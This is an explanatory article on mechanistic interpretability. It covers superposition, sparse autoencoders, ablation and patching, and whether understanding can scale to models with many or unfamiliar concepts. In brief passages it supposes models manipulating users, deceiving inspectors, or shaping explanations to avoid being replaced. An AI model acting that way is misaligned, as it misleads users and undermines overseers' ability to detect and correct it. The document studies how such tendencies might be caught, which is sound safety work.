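# Can mechanistic interpretability scale to models with far more concepts than humans use?

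## Features, circuits and mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the internal causes that produce it. Neural networks underlie chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. Developers design the training process that produces a network's capabilities, but nobody writes out the procedures the network follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

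Earlier interpretability researchers either built models simple enough to read, such as decision trees, or tried to identify which parts of an input had influenced a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a network solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues set a practical standard for success, under which people understand a network's decision process when they can use their knowledge of the mechanism to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to do something else useful, such as control the network more precisely.

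Much of mechanistic interpretability is a search for concepts, the distinctions that a network draws and then uses in further computation. What researchers look for inside a network and how they find it partly determine whether this search can scale to models that use far more concepts than people do.

### Neurons, weights and activations

A network operates on lists of numbers. An image enters as pixel values, and a sentence enters as numbers that stand for its words. Each layer of the network then computes a new list from the previous one. Each entry in a layer's list is a neuron, and its value for a given input is the neuron's activation.

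To compute a neuron's activation, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. Many networks then replace a negative result with zero, a step called ReLU. If a neuron has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, incoming activations of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. Activations of 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, which ReLU replaces with zero. One neuron can excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one.

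A layer's activations together form a vector. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) treat this vector as a point in activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space can correspond to a single neuron or to a mixture, such as two parts of one neuron to one part of another.

The weights and biases are the model's parameters, and a large language model can have billions or even trillions of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training sets their values. They start out random. The model then predicts the next word of a snippet of text, a separate algorithm adjusts every parameter to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. After training, researchers can read every parameter and record every activation, which is far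 more than neuroscientists can do with a brain, but having these numbers is not enough to explain how the model works.

### A circuit that detects cars

The clearest early explanations came from studying InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. After thousands of hours studying its neurons, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* (2020) that the network consists of understandable features. A feature is a pattern in the network's activity, often a direction, that researchers propose represents a concept. The team found features for edges and curves in early layers, and for floppy ears and wheels in later ones.

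One neuron in a middle-to-late layer responds to cars. It combines features from earlier layers for windows, wheels and car bodies, using weights that depend on position. Wheels excite it when they appear at the bottom of the patch of image it covers, and windows excite it when they appear at the top. The network was trained only to classify whole photographs, so the wheel and window features arose because they were useful for that task.

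A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections through which they jointly compute something. Many of the circuits that Olah and colleagues studied contain fewer than a dozen features, but circuits can be much larger.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The car neuron carries only one feature, but many neurons carry several. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether some subtle likeness connected the three by generating images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an illustration from language models, where one neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Toy Models of Superposition*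 (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with a single clean meaning seem rare in large language models.

Polysemanticity makes circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that researchers can't examine separately.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. The car circuit in InceptionV1 gives a small example. The layer after the car neuron has no pure car detector and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not appear in the same photograph, later layers can still tell which one is present, and the network does not need a separate neuron for cars.

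Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours to show how three features can fit into two numbers. Three equally spaced arrows, for red, green and blue, start from the centre of a flat sheet, where two numbers specify any point. A mixed colour is the point reached by following each arrow as far as the mixture requires. However, a dark red and a pale salmon land on the same point, because the green and blue in the salmon cancel part of its red. If no colour may mix more than two of the three ingredients, each point represents only one colour. The method therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. Features in language seem to be sparse, since any one sentence involves very little of what a model can recognise.

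Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

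They also warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues now consider the evidence from real networks ample. One of their examples is a language system's vector for the word "tie", which mixes components for clothing and for competition records. Superposition need not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. In a 2024 result described in the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues showed mathematically that random starting weights can produce such neurons even in a network with more neurons than features.

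### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If features lie along overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network trained to reconstruct the activations of the model under study as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that the model under study stays frozen. The SAE learns only from recordings of the model's activations.

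Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version on Pythia-70M, a small language model. They ran text through the model and recorded, for each token (a word or piece of a word), the activation vector *x* at a chosen layer, a list of 512 numbers. The SAE first encodes this vector:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

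*M* is the dictionary, a table in which each row is one candidate feature direction. It has more rows than *x* has numbers; a dictionary twice as large as the layer would have 1,024. The list *c* holds one coefficient per row, a measure of how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a bias that shifts the threshold at which each feature switches on. The SAE then reconstructs the original by adding up the feature directions, each multiplied by its coefficient:

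$$\hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

Here *M* with a superscript *T* is the same table with its rows turned into columns, and *x̂* is the SAE's copy of *x*. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖₂², is the sum of the squared differences between the original and the copy. The sparsity penalty is α times ‖*c*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Training pushes an entry to zero if it reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty, so only a few entries stay active. The researcher chooses α, and a larger value leaves fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a common variant that drops the penalty and instead keeps the *K* largest entries, setting all the others to zero.

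An SAE produces a list of features without names. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. Cunningham and colleagues automated this with a language model, which read sample texts, wrote a description of the feature, and then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts. They scored each feature by the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. On average, SAE features scored higher than neurons and the other decompositions they tried, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last one.

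Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses an SAE assumes that features are sparse and lie along linear directions. The SAE will still return a dictionary when a model's concepts take some other shape, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite recent work that finds such cases.

### Ablation and patching

A feature may activate whenever a text contains an apostrophe and still have no effect on the model's output. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the feature's activation and check whether the output changes.

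In ablation, researchers remove a component and see what changes. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in Pythia that responds to apostrophes. When they subtracted it from the model's activity, the next-token prediction that fell most was "s", which follows the apostrophe in possessives and in words such as "let's". This is what one would expect if the model uses the feature to predict what comes after an apostrophe.

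Patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. Cunningham and colleagues used it on sentences the model has to complete, such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is Bob. They first ran the model on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob and saved the feature coefficients at one layer. Then they ran it on the original sentence, replacing only the coefficients of a few chosen features at that layer with the saved ones. If those features carry the recipient's identity, the model's predictions should shift towards those it made for the Vanessa sentence. They did, and a given shift took fewer replacements with SAE features than with principal component analysis, a standard statistical way of splitting up vectors.

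The same interventions can test a whole circuit. If the account of the car detector is right, setting its weights from the wheel feature to zero should weaken its response to cars with visible wheels, and patching in activity from a photograph with wheels in the right place should strengthen its response. Olah and colleagues set all the weights in the circuit for curves by hand, according to their understanding of it, and the result closely mimicked the original detectors.

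Positive results are easier to interpret than negative ones. Quanta Magazine describes models in which other components took over the work of a part that researchers had switched off, so an ablation that has no effect does not prove that the part was idle. Researchers have also changed what a model appears to know about a concept by editing a different place from the one where strong evidence had located it. A successful edit shows that activity at that place can affect the behaviour, but not that the model normally stores the concept there.

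### Concepts, features and words

The apostrophe feature also illustrates the difference between a word, a concept and a feature. English has one word, "apostrophe", but Pythia has at least three features for it: one for the apostrophe before "s", another for cases like "they'll", and another for cases like "won't". Each of these finer distinctions that the model uses is a concept. The feature is the pattern of activity that represents the concept, and the word is a label that people attach afterwards.

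A feature can be real even if its label is wrong. Among the first five features that Cunningham and colleagues list for one layer, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. The description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so it did not help predict when its feature would be active. The low score could mean that the feature does not represent a single concept, or that the language model described it badly.

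Peng and colleagues likewise treat the step from a feature to a description as a separate problem. But in practice they identify a concept by its description in natural language, which excludes any concept nobody has described. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but did not adopt this definition because it could also exclude unfamiliar concepts. For example, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that its makers would not at first recognise.

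InceptionV1 contains a mild example of this. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, apparently as a clue to where an object ends and a blurred background begins. They had not expected this feature, which had no English name, and it confused them for a while before they named it a high-low frequency detector. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for concepts that people could not grasp even with translation.

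### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Researchers use the word "mechanistic" loosely and sometimes inconsistently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four conditions that an explanation must meet to deserve it.

- **Model-level.** The explanation concerns the network itself. A chatbot also includes software that picks words from the network's predictions, and may include search tools or several models working together. An account of how the whole product behaves belongs to a different study.
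- **Ontic.** The explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. If someone says that a pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it, the story has causes and effects, but there is no aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** The explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. Ice cream sales rise on days with shark attacks, and that correlation supports a forecast without showing how either comes about.
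- **Falsifiable.** In Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, this means that the explanation yields predictions that a test could prove wrong, such as what will happen to the output when someone edits a given weight.

The account of the car detector does well on all four conditions. It concerns the network alone, its parts are neurons and weights that anyone can inspect, it describes how detecting wheels and windows leads to the car response, and it predicts the effect of cutting a connection. The ontic condition gets harder to check when the parts are SAE features, because nobody observes a feature directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that if an explanation keeps predicting a network's activity layer by layer, and keeps passing tests like patching, it would be a strange coincidence if its features weren't real.

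Mechanistic interpretability researchers want a faithful explanation to match a model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, because two procedures can give the same answers by different routes. They cannot always tell which explanation does this. Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other, although both explanations appeared valid.

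## The argument that understanding will stop scaling

Researchers have explained the car detector in InceptionV1 and the apostrophe features in Pythia, which are small parts of small networks. One argument holds that the same methods must eventually fail as models become more capable. It has five premises:

1. More capable models come to use far more concepts than people do.
2. The work of understanding a model's circuits grows at least as fast as the number of its concepts.
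3. A growing share of those concepts has no human counterpart.
4. Neither learning nor tools raise human understanding enough to keep up.
5. Interpretability succeeds only if people understand most of the model.

If all five are true, mechanistic interpretability stops working beyond some level of capability. But the conclusion doesn't need all five, because there are two separate ways to reach it.

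### Too many concepts, or too foreign

Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 lead to the problem of number, which is that a model may have too many concepts and connections for people to examine, even if each would be easy to understand. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an early form of this problem. There were far too many combinations of neurons acting as features for people to map, so researchers had smaller AIs map them. This had some success on a simple network of 512 neurons, but according to the essay, researchers were confused again by 2024–2025.

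*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that large models and complex behaviours take much more time and resources to analyse. The computation may be spread over many components, and most current methods for finding circuits explain only how a model produces a single token. A behaviour that unfolds over a long answer is much harder to isolate. This only partly supports premise 2, because it shows that the work grows with the size of the model and the length of the behaviour, but not that it grows as fast as the number of concepts.

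Premises 3, 4 and 5 give the problem of foreignness. Some of a model's concepts may have no human counterpart, however few concepts it has. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, define the foreign concepts as a set:

$$X = M \setminus H$$

*M* is the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. *H* is the subset that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them, and *X* is the rest. In these terms, premise 3 is that *X* makes up a growing share of *M*. Pierucci and colleagues, however, treat it as an open empirical question whether trained models have anything in *X* at all.

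Pierucci and colleagues argue that a network has plenty of room for foreign concepts. Three neurons that can each be on or off have eight possible joint states. A distinction divides those states into those that have some property and those that lack it, which can be done in 2⁸, or 256, ways. In general, *N* states allow 2<sup>*N*</sup> distinctions, so in a large network nearly all of them would be too complicated for any usable description. However, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, most are arbitrary groupings that play no part in the network's computation. The same count applies to the memory of a pocket calculator, so it does not by itself show that a network has foreign concepts.

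The features found so far look familiar, but that is not strong evidence against premise 3 either. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers usually start from a concept they already have, such as refusal or truthfulness, and search the model for it. Even when a method doesn't require a starting concept, researchers tend to judge the features it finds by whether they can label them sensibly. They would therefore find mostly familiar concepts even if the model had others.

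Refuting premise 1 or 2 answers only the problem of number, and refuting premise 3 answers only the problem of foreignness. Both problems also depend on premise 4. The problem of number requires that people and their tools cannot work fast enough, while the problem of foreignness requires that people cannot learn the concepts. *H* is not fixed, since a machine-only concept moves from *X* into *H* once people learn it. The problem of foreignness is therefore permanent only if some of these concepts are alien and people cannot learn them even with teaching.

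Premise 3 is also weaker than it looks. If the share of machine-only concepts rose tenfold, from 1 percent to 10 percent, and stayed there, people could still understand most of the model.

### A billion familiar concepts and a hundred unfamiliar ones

Two imagined models illustrate the difference between the problems. The first uses a billion concepts, all of them familiar, such as kinds of chair, tax rules and rhyme schemes. A person who spent one minute on each, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 8,000 years. A thousand people would need more than eight years to examine the concepts alone, without the connections between them.

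Familiar concepts can also be hard to find. In a review posted under a 2019 article about Olah's views, Daniel Filan pointed out that people understand their own concepts easily, but neuroscientists have trouble recovering those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of the brain.

The second model uses only a hundred concepts, but nobody recognises any of them. A small team could spend a month on each and test all 4,950 pairs for connections. The team could use ablation and patching to learn when concept 37 is active and how removing it changes the output. Pierucci and colleagues call this experimental identification. They separate it from semantic interpretation, which would explain in human terms what distinction concept 37 represents.

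It is debatable whether this team understands the second model. The team might meet Sharkey and colleagues' practical standard, which is being able to predict or control the network's behaviour, without naming concept 37. But they would have trouble predicting which new situations will activate it, because they can rely only on the situations they have already tested.

More staff or faster labelling would help a lot with the first model but very little with the second, and better teaching would do the reverse. Real models could have both problems, and then researchers would have to find the foreign concepts among a huge number of familiar ones before learning them.

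Current methods already run into both. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) examines how Anthropic researchers traced circuits in a language model. The researchers had to group features by hand into larger units, which is laborious, and supply the concepts that gave each group its meaning. Grouping gets harder with more features, and supplying concepts gets harder if the features match none that the researchers have.

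### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) explains a graph that Olah, lead author of *Zoom In*, used to describe how he expects interpretability to change as models get stronger. The graph includes the idea that stronger models will move beyond human concepts.

Very simple models are easy to interpret. Linear regression, for instance, adds up weighted inputs, and anyone can read the weights. Somewhat stronger models are confusing. Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled ones. As models improve further, their concepts get crisper. Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image classifier. He expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human-level performance. After that, their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien, and the models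 would become harder to interpret again.

Hubinger warned in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that "everything here is my interpretation of what Chris believes", but Olah replied in the comments that the post was "a pretty accurate description" of his views at the time. The curve therefore reflects what Olah thought, but it was an intuition based largely on image classifiers, and his agreement with the post doesn't establish whether stronger models follow it.

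"Alien" also had a milder meaning here than the one Ayonrinde and Jaburi give it. A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go far better than people, would fall on the curve. Olah could only speculate, but he hoped that people could understand its concepts with effort. He expected the downward slope to consist of concepts that are very useful once mastered but increasingly hard to understand. On this view, the curve falls because understanding takes more effort, and there is no particular point at which it becomes impossible. Hubinger himself suspected that the fall came from assuming a human overseer without AI assistance.

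The curve supports premise 3 but not premises 1 and 2, because it concerns how clear a model's concepts are, not how many it has. Olah had already accepted that the number could be very large. He compared full interpretability to turning a network back into code that people can read, and Hubinger reports that Olah thought the result might be as big as the entire Linux kernel. Olah believed people could still understand all of it if they were willing to put in enough work, if necessary by inspecting every neuron.

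### Scaling and superintelligence

In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah answered a listener's question about whether a superintelligent system might do things too complex for people to understand. He separated a general worry about larger networks from a specific worry about systems smarter than people.

He called the first concern very reasonable and the main downside of studying circuits. The largest circuit researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. He was still optimistic, partly because he expected features to get clearer in larger models and because circuits contain repeated patterns that people can learn once and reuse. He also thought it wasn't crazy to imagine a thousand people systematically auditing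 networks if the stakes were high enough.

On the second, he said that some models were already better than he was at narrow tasks, such as telling dog breeds apart, and that he had learned from studying them. He quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who suggested that there may be thoughts people cannot think, just as there are sounds they cannot hear. He then quoted a reply by Bret Victor, who designs tools for thinking, that people cannot hear ultrasound but can see it by connecting a microphone to a screen. Interpretability tools might similarly put a model's unfamiliar concepts into a form that people can use.

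This directly challenges premise 4, but so far only by analogy. A microphone and screen show that a sound is present and the shape of its wave. A tool that did the same for a foreign concept would let researchers identify it experimentally, but they might still not know what it means.

Olah also allowed that there could be a threshold beyond which a model's thoughts become too alien for people to understand at all. This goes further than the growing difficulty he had described in 2019. He thought that where the threshold lies was an empirical question. He would consider it a big win if people could understand human-level and somewhat stronger systems well enough to be confident that they were safe, even if understanding failed beyond that point.

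His division closely but not exactly matches the distinction between the number of concepts and their foreignness, because a model can have foreign concepts without being smarter than people. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of an electronic nose, which represents a smell as the changing responses of several gas sensors. A fairly weak model trained on such readings might learn useful distinctions that match nothing in human perception.

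### Sarkar's race against complexity

*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) makes a broader case for pessimism, about explanations of AI systems in general and especially explanations of individual predictions. Sarkar starts from the finding in user research that too much information overwhelms people and defeats the purpose of an explanation. This limits how much any explanation can contain. Because the limit stays fixed as models grow, explanations have to leave out more. An explanation that can hold a thousand numbers can include one in every thousand parameters of a model with a million, but only one in every billion parameters of a model with a trillion.

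Sarkar compares the difficulty of explaining a network from its parameters to the three-body problem in physics. Physicists know the equations that govern three bodies moving under gravity but have no general formula for where the bodies will be.

Sarkar then considers "brain-scale" models, which would be about as complex as human behaviour. People cannot observe one another's thoughts and have only limited access to their own. They also explain themselves for a purpose, and a brain-scale model might likewise learn to give explanations that keep users engaged or help it avoid being replaced. Sarkar expects some of these models' behaviour to have no satisfactory explanation, and predicts an "explainability crisis" in which people want more explanations than they can get.

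The ceiling supports premise 4 less than it seems to, because it limits what one person can take in from one explanation. A research field can divide a model among many people and build up knowledge over years. A programmer can understand part of the Linux kernel without holding all of it in mind. Sarkar also notes that engineers can model flowing water without tracking its particles, so the number of parts does not by itself determine how long a useful explanation has to be.

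Sarkar concludes that explainability probably is in a race against complexity and may never win it, but that this matters less than it seems. An employee who says they were late because the bus was cancelled has given a good explanation without describing their neurons. Most uses of AI are also mundane, and a model can be useful for them even if nobody can explain it. This is a good reason to reject premise 5 for spelling correction, but it is much less reassuring for a powerful system that might be manipulating its users.

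### Three standards of success

Premise 5 assumes a demanding standard, which some descriptions of the field encourage. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes Olah's research as an attempt to open the black box and "understand all its pieces". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the field as promising to fully uncover a network's computations, although research so far has covered only toy models and small fragments of larger ones.

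In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah described three levels of success, from the most ambitious to the least:

- **Complete understanding.** People understand everything that is going on inside a model and can be confident that none of it is unsafe.
- **Targeted understanding.** People cannot understand the entire model but can carefully analyse a small part of it, for example to tell whether it is being manipulative right now.
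- **Probabilistic understanding.** People catch some problems some of the time, without claiming to catch every problem of any kind.

The argument is strongest against complete understanding. Understanding a billion concepts would take an enormous amount of work even if they were all familiar, and complete understanding would be impossible if the model had even one concept that humans couldn't grasp.

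For targeted understanding, premise 5 is false as it stands. The argument then holds only if the chosen part itself contains too many concepts, or concepts too foreign, for people to understand. If manipulation involved 10,000 of the billion concepts in the first imagined model, one person could spend a minute on each in about 21 working days. But researchers would first have to find those 10,000 and be sure they had not missed others that matter.

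For probabilistic understanding, the argument no longer predicts failure, only a lower rate of success. Suppose that a dangerous tendency affects *k* of a model's concepts, that inspecting any one of them would reveal it, and that researchers inspect a randomly chosen fraction *p* of all the concepts. Their chance of catching the problem is approximately:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If researchers inspect 1 percent of a model's concepts and a tendency affects 300 of them, they have about a 95 percent chance of catching it. If the model has ten times as many concepts, the tendency still affects 300, and the researchers can do no more work than before, they inspect only 0.1 percent and the chance falls to about 26 percent. The chance is also about 26 percent if the model stays the same size but its concepts are so foreign that researchers recognise only one in ten of the warning signs they look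 at. They would almost always miss a tendency that affects only one concept, and they might also miss one in a model that deceives the people inspecting it.

A 26 percent chance is far too low to certify that any one model is safe. But when researchers catch a problem, they can start over before releasing the model. Olah added that repeated checks on increasingly powerful systems could help society judge how common safety problems are, even if nobody is confident of catching them in the final system.

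## How many concepts a model can hold

To test the premise that capable models use far more concepts than people do, researchers would need to count people's and models' concepts in the same unit. They have rough counts of human words and of model features, but no common unit.

### What a human vocabulary leaves out

*How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) estimates from earlier studies and a large crowdsourcing experiment that an average 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows 42,000 lemmas. A lemma is the plain form of a word, so "display", "displays" and "displayed" count once. The estimate ranges from 27,000 for the lowest 5 percent of people to 52,000 for the highest 5 percent. Between the ages of 20 and 60, the average person learns another 6,000 lemmas.

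These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a word. If "nomad", "nomadic" and "nomadism" count as one family, the same 20-year-old knows only 11,100 families. Brysbaert and colleagues also describe a much higher estimate from an older study by Hartmann, who took 50 words at regular intervals from a dictionary of 400,000 and asked students to define them. The students defined 26.9 on average, so Hartmann estimated their vocabulary at about 215,000 words.

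The count of lemmas also leaves out much of what people know, including the names of people and places, and the faces, voices and tunes they can tell apart without having a word for them. Brysbaert and colleagues add 4,200 expressions whose meaning does not follow from their parts, but *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* cites Jackendoff's estimate that an average adult understands 25,000 idioms. On the other hand, Brysbaert and colleagues count a word as known even if a person knows little more than that it exists.

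A bigger difficulty is that people combine words into new concepts. With 42,000 lemmas, there are about 1.8 billion ordered pairs. Most are useless, but if one pair in a thousand named something worth distinguishing, as "tax haven" and "night bus" do, there would be 1.8 million two-word concepts, and longer phrases would add more with no clear limit. Vocabulary size therefore counts only the stored parts. Models can combine features too, so a fair comparison would count either the stored parts of both the model and the person or everything each can build from them.

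### How many directions fit in a layer

The number of features a layer can hold in superposition depends on how much overlap the network can tolerate. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more if the cosine of each pair can be anywhere between −ε and ε, where ε is a small number.

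A short argument gives a number that is certain to fit. If someone picks two directions at random, the probability that they overlap by more than ε is at most 2*e*<sup>−*d*ε²/2</sup>. A set of *N* directions contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than *N*²*e*<sup>−*d*ε²/2</sup>. That expression equals 1 when

$$N = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

An average below one means that at least some random sets of this size contain no bad pair at all.

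For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 10.24 and *N*, the number of directions, is about 28,000. Tripling the width to 12,288 dimensions triples the exponent to 30.72 and cubes *N*, which becomes about 20 trillion.

These figures are guaranteed minimums, not estimates of what a real layer contains, and they vary enormously with the choice of ε. If ε falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the formula gives only 13 directions for the smaller layer, even though 4,096 perpendicular ones fit in it. If ε rises to 0.2, it gives about 6 × 10¹⁷. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that keeping every pair of directions well apart does not guarantee that a network can recover the features when several are active together.

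Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores 12 million features in random directions, and 300 of them are active at strength 1. Each active feature adds an error, typically about 1/64 in size, to the reading of every other feature. The errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel, and the sum of all 300 is typically about √300/64, or 0.27. If the next layer counted a feature as present whenever its reading was above 0.5, it would wrongly count about 3 percent of the absent features, or nearly 400,000.

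The extra width a layer needs for each additional active feature depends on how the network reads the features back. Shi and colleagues compare two methods. To recover every possible combination of features with one fixed linear map, a layer needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. A method that searches for the sparsest combination consistent with the activations needs a width roughly proportional to that number. With both methods, the required width grows only with the logarithm of the total number of stored features, so a layer can store a very large number of features if very few are active at a time.

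### Storing a feature and computing one

The number of features a model can store is still a poor measure of how many concepts it has, because a concept has to take part in the model's computation. A network that can store "is a dog" and "is wet" does not automatically have a feature for wet dogs. Some neurons have to combine the two, and doing this for many features at once takes much more of the network's capacity than storing them.

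*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of tasks, a network needs many more neurons to compute features than to store them. One such task is computing AND, where an output is active only when two particular inputs are both active. Computing *m* features of this kind takes at least on the order of √(*m* log *m*) neurons and *m* log *m* parameters, while storing *m* features can take as few as log *m* neurons. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of the number of features a network computes.

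The lower bound comes from counting the possible orders of a network's outputs. A general-purpose network must be able to produce its outputs in any order, depending on how its parameters are set, so the parameters must hold enough bits to specify one order. Ten outputs have 3,628,800 possible orders, and specifying one takes 22 bits. For *m* outputs, it takes roughly *m* log *m* bits.

According to Shi and colleagues, a network of width *d* with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can compute at most on the order of *d*²/log *d* features. Leaving out constant factors, which could be large, this gives about 1.4 million features for a width of 4,096 and 11 million for a width of 12,288. A layer of the larger width has room for 20 trillion directions, almost two million times as many. For a whole model with 70 billion parameters, the rule that *m* features need *m* log *m* parameters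 gives about two billion features.

These figures are for a network that could be set to any task in a large family, and a particular task may need much less. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single layer can compute the AND of every pair of inputs with far fewer neurons than there are pairs, as long as few inputs are active at once. Shi and colleagues caution that this holds only for very large networks. In one version of the result, the required width grows with the eighth power of a logarithm, a factor of about 25 billion for a million inputs.

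Hänni and colleagues also found that suitable random, untrained networks make every such AND readable from their activations. So being able to read a combination of two features from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Counting everything readable would greatly overstate the number of concepts.

It is less clear whether training produces networks that compute more features than they have neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over one small example. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 sparse inputs. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that individual neurons were helping to compute more than one output. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up also mixed the inputs together slightly, and that the advantage disappeared without the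 mixing. In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing and varied the penalty for errors. With the usual squared penalty, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. With a penalty that weighted large errors more heavily, it spread the computation across neurons, using five to seven for each input. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but in this example it depended on the training objective.

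### The dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic tried to list the features of a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model. Each SAE used an average of fewer than 300 features per token and reproduced at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

The dictionaries differed in size, and many of their entries were dead, meaning that they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

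| Entries in the dictionary | Share dead | Live entries | Entries for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the waste. Some of the dead entries may not have been waste, though, because an entry for something that comes up once in a hundred million tokens would probably never activate in a sample of ten million.

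Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic found over 30 million features in this model. That figure appears to include dead features, which never activated on the test sample. About 12 million features did activate.

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Sonnet could name every London borough, and tens of streets in many of them. To look for a borough's entry in the dictionary, they gave the model a prompt containing the borough's name and took the five entries that activated most strongly on the last token. The model then wrote a description of each entry, and a person judged whether any description was specific to that borough. They found entries for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

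Whether a concept had an entry depended largely on how often it appeared in text. The researchers checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Elements mentioned often almost always had an entry, while rarely mentioned ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had about an even chance of getting its own entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live entries for an even chance.

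Amodei says Anthropic believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The rule about rarity makes that figure easier to understand but doesn't confirm it. The rule predicts how big a dictionary must be before a rare concept gets its own entry, though the model may not have a separate feature for that concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. A borough missing from the dictionary might be stored as a combination in the same way.

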